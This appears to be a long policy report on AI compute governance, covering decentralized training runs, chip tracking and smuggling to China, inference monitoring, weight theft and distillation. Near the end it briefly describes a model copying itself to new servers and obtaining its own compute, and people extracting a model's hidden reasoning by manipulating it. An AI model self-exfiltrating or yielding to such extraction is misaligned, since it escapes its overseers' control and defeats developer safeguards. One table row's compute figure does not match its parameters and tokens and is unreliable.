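Google owned all the chips in its experiments, whereas in decentralized training many parties contribute hardware and nobody controls all of it. Several start-ups have trained models in roughly this way. The compute figures in the table come from a standard rule, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (pieces of text) and by six.

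| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 at a time |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at a time, at least 70 in total |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines in total |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 chips |

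The company Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, a training run that used DiLoCo with approved participants. The model scored only 33% on MMLU, the knowledge test, where guessing would give 25%. But the run was small, and Epoch AI rates the model about level with one trained in the ordinary way with a similar amount of compute.

Its successor, INTELLECT-2, involved a later stage of training. More than 800 machines generated worked solutions to problems, which Prime Intellect used to improve the reasoning of an existing 32-billion-parameter model. This work suits scattered machines because each can write solutions without waiting for the others. However, later tests suggested that the finished model was slightly worse than the original, and it is unclear whether the decentralized method was the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in the conventional way.

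Covenant-72B is the largest decentralized run so far by compute. Anyone could join without approval, and a blockchain system scored each participant's contribution and paid for useful work. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so communication took less than 6% of the time. Communication took 18% of the time in INTELLECT-1, even though that model was one-seventh the size.

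Covenant-72B scored 67% on MMLU, slightly above Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, and did somewhat worse on several other tests. It used little more than half as much training data as LLaMA-2-70B, but that model dates from 2023. If training needs fall threefold a year, a developer in 2026 should have been able to match LLaMA-2-70B with less than a tenth of its compute, and Covenant-72B used more than half. The weak result may be due more to the data and training recipe than to the scattered hardware. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have enjoyed using such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

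Pluralis-8B used much less compute than Covenant-72B but came closer to training by volunteers with ordinary machines, because most participants used consumer graphics cards. Each machine held only some of the model's layers, so no participant needed hardware big enough for the whole model. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional run on H100s, and the model learned almost as well from that text.

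Orion-100B has the most parameters, but its developer stopped the run after about two days to save money. Cruz describes the run in *Orion-100B* as a demonstration that the system works, not a complete training run. It used about 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B.

### The distance from the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized models had used about a thousandth of the training compute of the largest conventional ones, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, a decentralized model released eight months after Grok 4, still used only a thousandth of the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

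The compute used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years. But its growth may already have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came about 16 months later, so growth between them was roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, though neither Pluralis-8B nor Orion-100B came close to Covenant-72B's compute.

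Epoch AI thinks getting people to contribute enough chips is probably a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak. In 100 days, a network with that much raw power could perform 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), about what OpenAI used for GPT-4. But simulating proteins is a very different task from training AI, and a training network would lose some of its power to communication. The upper limit could be higher than Folding@home's peak. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI, but they cost about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

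From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold. It suggests that the fast growth could last three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, runs would grow that much in only one to three years. Either way, it does not expect decentralized training to reach the frontier this decade.

As the earlier sections showed, a developer can train a dangerous model without reaching the frontier. Covenant-72B used about half the compute at which the MIRI agreement would ban a training run. Pluralis-8B exceeded the agreement's threshold for requiring approval, and was trained mostly on hardware that export controls don't cover. Epoch AI concludes that any regulation that relies on training happening in large data centres will miss models of the size that networks of scattered hardware can train.

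### One company with several large data centres

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) urge policymakers to distinguish a company that links its own data centres from a community that pools its machines. The techniques overlap, but the consequences for governments are very different.

Companies have started to link data centres because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. It divides the work among data centres near 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. This network would let the sites exchange updates after every step, without DiLoCo, and communication would add at most five days to a 100-day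 run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer training on a single campus if it can get enough power, because one site is simpler to run and future training methods might need faster connections. But Google has trained a model across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

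This kind of distributed training is not much of a threat to compute controls. The smallest site in the example would draw 300 megawatts, about twelve times as much as the cluster of 20,000 H100s described at the start, and one company would be responsible for all 23 sites. The legal thresholds in Europe and California are based on the number of operations in a training run, wherever they take place, so splitting the run doesn't change the developer's duties. It would mainly make local power shortages less of an obstacle for the leading companies.

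### A state with many hidden sites

A government that wanted to break a treaty could pay for some extra computation and its own cables, but it would have trouble hiding a large data centre from satellites and foreign intelligence. If it could divide the work among many small sites, inspectors might not notice any of them. Even if they found one, they might not be able to prove it was part of a larger project.

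Low-communication training could make a compute limit fail sooner. In the formula from the previous section, U is the compute an owner can gather without being monitored. When training required a single cluster, U depended on the largest cluster that inspectors would miss. With low-communication training, U depends on all the owner's unmonitored chips, minus the losses from spreading them out.

A state that secretly spread training across scattered sites would still have to get the chips, and it would need more of them than for an ordinary run because distributed training is less efficient. Smaller sites are harder to find, but the state would need more of them, which lowers efficiency and involves more people who might reveal the project. No published experiment resembles such a project, so there is little evidence of how well it would work at the scale of a leading model.

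Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a private developer divides a training run among chips rented from several cloud companies so that none of them sees its full size. Low-communication training methods make this more practical, though the researchers are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

### Volunteers with ordinary machines

A volunteer network is easy to find because it has to advertise for members, but it is hard to stop. If a data centre is training or running a dangerous model, the authorities can order its owner to turn it off. In a fully decentralized network, the machines would coordinate with one another and carry on when some left, so no single owner could shut the network down. Kryś and colleagues call this a loss of "shutdownability".

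As of July 2025, no network was fully decentralized, and later runs also had central parts. The company behind Pluralis-8B ran the service that admitted new machines and assigned them work. Covenant-72B depended on commercial cloud storage and on a validator, a program that chose which contributions to use. For now, a government that wanted to stop such a run would at least know whom to approach. Developers hope to remove these central parts, and if they succeed, authorities would have far fewer options.

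Kryś and colleagues also expect decentralized training to help spread advanced abilities. It adds little at present, because anyone can download open models only months behind the frontier, whereas Covenant-72B was about two years behind. This would change if the companies publishing their weights stopped, by choice or under a new law. Volunteers might then be the main source of open models, and they could start from the best weights already published. The later stages of training, which improve a model's reasoning, are especially well suited to scattered machines.

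Decentralized training could also have benefits. People might let a model learn from their private data if the data never left their machines, and collectively owned models could reduce the power of a few large companies. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good overall. They think governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and defenders can prepare for what it produces.

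### Why large chip owners would still lead

Low-communication training lets developers spread their chips across more places, but it doesn't reduce the number they need. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the companies with the most chips to keep building the most advanced models. These companies can adopt any technique that works for volunteers, and Google, which owns some of the world's largest data centres, developed DiLoCo. Good hardware will also remain expensive, partly because fast memory can make up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. The Covenant-72B training run was open to everyone, but joining required a machine that, according to Cruz, costs about $50 an hour to rent, so most people couldn't take part.

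Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain important. A country short of advanced chips can now more easily combine the ones it has, but it will still have fewer than its rival. The argument is weaker for small groups, since consumer graphics cards could eventually be enough for what they want to train.

### Proposed responses

The MIRI agreement would restrict research into training across scattered sites. That could prevent further progress, but the main methods are already public, and Pluralis Research has published the code for its system.

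Kryś and colleagues mainly want cloud companies to verify who their customers are, watch for signs of very large training runs and share information with one another, since a single company may see only part of a run. In 2025 they thought this work was moving too slowly. They also suggest focusing export controls more on the memory speed of chips and on the equipment that connects chips within a server, which could allow more precise control over what buyers can do with the chips.

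Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that hidden distributed training is feasible, though more expensive than ordinary training. The paper recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and registration rules based on a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. Memory limits how large a model, or part of a model, a site can hold. Whistleblowers and accountants could expose a large hidden project without anyone spotting its buildings from above, because it would still have to buy equipment, pay for electricity and employ people at many sites.

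Chip tracking is probably the most important of these measures because it starts when chips are sold and does not depend on how the owner later arranges them. If most large purchases are on record, a missing shipment is suspicious whether the chips went to one warehouse or a hundred. Tracking would do little about consumer cards that people already own, and Kryś and colleagues note that nobody has precisely estimated how much computing power those cards could contribute to a single training run.

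## Whether AI chips can be counted and tracked

A register of AI chips could record new chips at the factory or chips already in use. Recording them at the factory is much easier because there are few factories and many owners. But a register of only new chips would miss every chip sold before it began, including those already smuggled.

### Counting new chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is another bottleneck in the AI chip supply chain, along with TSMC's chip plants and ASML's lithography machines. Each AI chip needs HBM, which consists of stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Each model of AI chip uses a known number of stacks, so an inspector could compare the memory plants' output with the chip plants' output and notice if processors were missing from the count.

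Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. New ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature, so a different kind of factory is unlikely to appear suddenly. Among chips already sold, smuggled ones may lack the financial and shipping records that would show where they went. Governments may also keep inspectors out of military data centres, and a government that expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand.

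The industry's rapid growth would help a register that started late to catch up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If capacity kept growing at that rate and nobody scrapped old chips, a register of new chips alone would cover 62% of the world's AI compute after one year and 85% after two. But growth may slow. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

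The number of unregistered chips would stay the same even as their share of the total fell. In January 2026, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A search that found 99% of them would have missed 150,000. Anyone who gathered those chips in one place could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 26 days.

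Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs records suggest that 72% of the compute produced since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months.

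Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute in January 2026, so a government could locate most of it by asking them for their records. The other 29%, more than four million H100-equivalents, would take far more work to find because it belongs to many smaller cloud companies, governments and other buyers in dozens of countries.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The best evidence about missing chips concerns China, because the United States restricts sales there and investigators have looked for violations. Court cases can show that smuggling happens, but researchers estimating the total have to guess how much went undetected.

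In a June 2025 working paper for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. They extrapolated from known cases, and their estimates range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, but the share could have been from 1% to 40%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. The figure combines two estimates. The first, with a median of 530,000, starts with chips outside China that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted or have gone missing. The second, with a median of 700,000, multiplies the number of dealers in China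 by the number of chips each one sells.

The logic of the first estimate is simple:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of these reached China and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, which is Epoch AI's median guess, the total smuggled to China is 564,000. The total would be 176,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.4 million at 10%. These rates are the limits of Epoch AI's range, so uncertainty about detection alone can account for nearly the whole spread in the estimated total. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are thought to be about 25% and 33%, but chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect.

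Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged chips. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the total did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Another case, in which a plea deal indicates that the chips reached China, involved only 1,776 H100s.

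The study also cites an estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The three estimates are not independent, so they support each other less than they seem to. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its count of dealers on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers or how much they sell, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

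### What the trade statistics add

Customs records provide a separate check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also looked for diverted chips in trade data and six months of government records. It said its count was almost certainly too low because it included only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

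Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the total much higher. In *No Red Flags*, a December report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, they say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They rely partly on private data and give no margin of error.

China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, even if it arrived through a third country such as Malaysia. The gap therefore shows that many servers arrive indirectly, but not that they are illegal, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

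To distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, Nanos and colleagues look at prices. The servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. The researchers value this trade at a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026. If the chips cost as much per unit of computing power as those in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all years up to 2025. This is strong evidence that many AI servers reach China indirectly, and it doesn't require guessing what share of smuggling is detected. But prices can't show which of the servers contained restricted chips.

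A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws about 25 megawatts, so the 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.2 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, and at the average efficiency of the world's AI chips in January 2026, the same power would run about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. That is above Epoch AI's upper limit, but the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of an additional year.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
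|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues, December 2026 | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

### Nvidia's changed account

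Nvidia used to deny that its chips were reaching China illegally. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* quotes the company as saying "there is no evidence of chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang had known since 2024 of a US government investigation into Megaspeed. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

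Huang's testimony establishes that smuggling happens, but he gave no total, and Nvidia may not have one. The Megaspeed episode also shows the limits of leaving inspections to a manufacturer, which can refuse to sell a customer more chips but can't enter the customer's building without permission.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally allowed when Epoch AI published its smuggling study. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) and attributes most of it to domestic chips and rented foreign ones. A location check would not flag a rented chip, because the chip would be where its owner said it was. To find out who was using it, a government would need the cloud company's customer records.

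### What the tracking tools can do

Most of the tools for finding a chip already exist in some form, but those for determining what it is being used for are much less ready.

| Tool | What it can show | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership register | Who should have each chip | Companies have their own sales records; there is no worldwide register |
| Inspection | Which chips are at a site that day | Usable now, if the inspectors have access |
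| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Tracking software is in use; versions secure against a hostile state need better-protected chips |
| Workload classifier | Whether a chip is probably training a model | Works in cooperative data centres; untested against deliberate evasion |
| Limits on links between chips | That a group of chips can't easily join a large run | Needs small changes to existing technology, plus inspections |
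| On-chip meter | How many operations a chip has performed | No working prototype |

Scher and Thiergart point out that checking a chip register through site visits and cameras needs no new technology, only permission to enter. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect and can be small if training is distributed.

Random inspections are better at detecting widespread smuggling than smuggling from a single site. Suppose 1,000 foreign sites have registered chips, and 50 of them have secretly sold some. Inspectors who visited 60 sites at random would have about a 96% chance of reaching at least one of the 50. If only one site had sold its chips, they would have a 6% chance of reaching it. If a single hidden cluster could undermine a treaty, inspectors would have to visit nearly every site or know where to look.

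Inspectors could use location checks based on signal delays to decide where to look. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so they think the chips would probably need better protection against tampering. A missing signal doesn't prove that a chip has been smuggled, since a disconnected or broken chip also sends none, but it gives inspectors a reason to visit.

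Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can track the company's processors for US government audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The requirement should make it harder for a company like Megaspeed to lose 50,000 chips unnoticed. It wouldn't reveal chips that were smuggled earlier and never connected to the system.

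### Telling training from inference

Enforcing a treaty that banned large training runs but let companies keep running models for customers would require knowing what the chips were doing. Training uses power, memory and network connections in distinctive patterns that software can be trained to recognise. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on operators who disguise their work, and they are less accurate when training is spread across several cloud companies.

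Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 jobs are illegal training runs and that the classifier correctly identifies 95% of both legal and illegal jobs. It would flag nine or ten illegal runs and about 50 legal jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors could investigate every alarm if they had access to the code, but data centre owners would resist sharing it with a rival country.

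Scher and Thiergart describe another approach, in which a data centre records how it used its chips and inspectors verify enough of the record to show that too little time was left for a prohibited run. The inspectors might repeat a sample of the jobs in a second data centre that both countries trust. Building such a centre would be difficult. The operator of a data centre with 10,000 H100s would also have to account for about 99% of the chips' time over a year to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, the point at which the MIRI agreement would ban training. The chips provide 88 million chip-hours a year, and a run of that size takes less than a million at the speed assumed for the 10^26 FLOP run.

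Inspectors could instead limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send answers to customers but not to exchange updates in an ordinary training run. Scher and Thiergart considered this especially promising in 2024, partly because inspectors would need no access to the code. It looks less secure now that low-communication methods have reduced the data that chips must exchange during training. The limit would still prevent ordinary large runs, but stopping runs that use these methods might require a limit so strict that it also interfered with permitted work.

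The most direct solution would be a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip. One proposed design has 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100, so chip area is not the main obstacle. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to help programmers find faults, and Ansari considers them too easy for a hostile owner to manipulate. Another option is a secure processor in a sealed enclosure beside the chip. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips.

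Ansari compares 20 such tools and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. These tools don't have to be unbreakable, because a seal that reliably shows tampering can be enough to trigger an inspection, as it is for nuclear material. But an inspection can restore confidence only if the government concerned lets inspectors in.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some tracking of exported chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The department could choose inspections, company statements or location signals, so the law might not lead to location tracking.

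In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and adds that the representatives never put this in writing. Nvidia's own tracking software supports Foster's account, at least for ordinary customers, but it doesn't show that the system would withstand a government determined to defeat it.

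In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the bill's March version for calling only for "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice so that owners can't prepare. The criticism is sound, though the Commerce Department could presumably fix this when it writes the rules.

By 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was about to be added to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills that would tighten US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed the day before, according to Faisal. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law if it stays in the final text.

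The Act applies to exports, which makes sense for a law against smuggling, but almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. A treaty limiting what everyone may train would need the same records for American data centres, as well as records from Chinese factories, over which Congress has no authority.

### China's own chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even after using stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.9 million for the United States. David Feith, who cites these figures in a piece for the Hudson Institute, says Huawei's new Ascend 950PR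 is still slower than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Memory is the main limit on Huawei's AI chip output for now. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI thinks its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had already identified memory as the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. The processors are also hard to make because China can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC instead prints fine patterns with older equipment, which takes more steps and ruins more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* cites SMIC's low yields as a further limit on Huawei's output.

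Developers also have trouble using the chips that Huawei does make. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. They can still train models on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on Huawei chips and has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

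A few per cent of Nvidia's output makes little difference to who has the most compute, but it is a lot of chips to leave out of a treaty's count. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the Institute for Progress estimate is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. One year's production, gathered in one place, could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 10 to 25 days. An American tracking law would not cover these chips.

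Inspectors could count AI chips if China let them into its chip factories, which are still few. For now, they could also look for secret factories by tracing foreign lithography machines, since the manufacturers know where they delivered them. That would stop working for new factories if China learned to build its own advanced lithography machines.

A second supply chain would also weaken tracking in other countries. If only American companies had to track their chips, a buyer who wanted to avoid tracking could choose Huawei's instead. Huawei can't yet make enough chips for China, so it has few to sell abroad. But Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030. A register that covered only American chips would then miss a growing share of new production.

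## What limits on training achieve once a dangerous model exists

A complete register of chips would help governments prevent a large training run, but it would do much less about a model that someone had already trained. A large run uses an industrial site for weeks or months. The result is a file that anyone can copy and run on a single rack of equipment.

### The gap between training and running a model

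Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one copy takes only a few. That number depends largely on memory, because the chips normally have to hold all the weights at once. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold a one-terabyte model, the size of the top open models, and 16 leave some room for the text the model is processing. The MIRI agreement would also let clusters of up to 16 H100s go unregistered. Training therefore takes roughly 600 to 6,000 times as many chips as the largest unregistered cluster would have.

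Future models may be too large to run on a small number of chips. GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had planned to release in November 2026, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it would need 38 H100s. But GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released that month instead, has 750 billion parameters and would fit on ten. Z.ai says a new design lets it perform as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, better methods are reducing the hardware needed to run a model of a given ability, as well as the compute needed to train one. Someone short of chips can also keep part of a model in cheaper memory and accept slower answers.

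### What governments would have to control

The treaty Barnett describes would let companies keep running today's models, which Barnett doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training. They could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or verify that each chip ran only approved models. Either way, they would have to watch every cluster big enough to run one copy of the model. A search that found 99% of the world's AI chips as of January 2026 would miss 150,000 H100-equivalents, which could hold more than 9,000 copies of a one-terabyte model.

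*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None is adequate against a capable state running its own model. Cloud companies would find inference harder to police than training, because they would have to check huge numbers of small, automated requests instead of a few long jobs. Reading people's requests also intrudes much more on their privacy than monitoring training does.

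A nonproliferation regime therefore has to prevent anyone from training the first dangerous model, or secure its weights and control clusters of about a dozen chips. Barnett thinks prevention would be far less burdensome. Developers would have to stop some way before models become dangerous, because someone could modify a fairly safe model into a harmful one or use it to automate the research that leads to one. Companies have a strong incentive to build an automated researcher, and its danger is less obvious than that of a model that can design weapons.

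### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

A government that trained a dangerous model and later deleted every copy might have no way to convince a rival that it had done so. An inspector who suspects that uranium is missing can measure what is left, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so inspecting the original would not show whether other copies exist.

Training also produces many copies of a model, because developers run many instances on different chips and regularly save the weights so that they can resume after a fault. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and warns that even a tamper-proof log of all these copies might not be enough, because someone could recover the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off. The developer could do this much more easily than a foreign spy, since the hardware is in its own building.

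A hidden copy would be most useful to a state that was about to abandon a treaty. The state could start using the dangerous model at once, without a long training run that might alert the other side. Barnett recommends monitoring a developer's inference and watching for leaks as soon as such a model exists, but admits that a copy may already exist elsewhere by then.

### Published and stolen weights

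Publishing a model is the simplest way to spread its abilities. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, two Chinese models with advanced hacking skills. If a developer shared a dangerous model with only a few people, the authorities might stop it from spreading further, though they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy. Barnett thinks that after thousands of downloads, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running the model.

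A model that could copy itself to new servers and obtain its own computing power would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the global internet. Even these measures might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

A thief who has access to a model can copy it quickly. Sending a one-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, and less if the thief compresses it first. Evidence about theft is harder to find than evidence about publication, since the owner of a stolen model still has the original and may not notice the theft.

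Chip controls can keep AGI in few hands only if the companies that train it protect the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies can protect them from terrorists but not from a rival superpower. If so, controls on China's chips might delay China's first AGI only until its spies stole an American one. China would then have the model but fewer chips to run it on.

### Training on another model's answers

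A developer can use distillation to copy much of a stronger model's ability without obtaining its weights. AI companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI calls systematic distillation without permission "adversarial distillation."

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. Some of its details are doubtful. For example, it says DeepSeek took data from GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

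The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens. Training on that much text takes little compute. By the standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token can train on about 17 billion tokens before the run reaches 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI agreement would require approval. A developer needs a reasonably good model to start from, but it can download one.

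American companies took several steps against distillation in 2026:

- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected attempts, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April.
- Anthropic clarified which people and businesses its regional restrictions cover, with effect from 12 November, and OpenAI began screening services that give their users direct access to its models on 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).
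- OpenAI made it harder to extract its models' private reasoning, the step-by-step working that users don't normally see. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes people who obtained this reasoning by manipulating the model, without breaking into any database.

Contracts also forbid some of this copying. Anthropic's terms for schools, for instance, prohibit customers from using its service to train competing models. But a contract is little use against someone using a false name in another country, so the technical defences matter more.

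OpenAI found that models trained on another model's exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than models trained on summaries of it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that users need to see the reasoning to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. Hiding it does harm honest customers in this way.

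Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The company calls this early evidence, and it can't easily count the attempts it fails to detect. A 90% cut might also leave distillers with a lot of data. Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in September, and a tenth of those would be more than 2.3 million.

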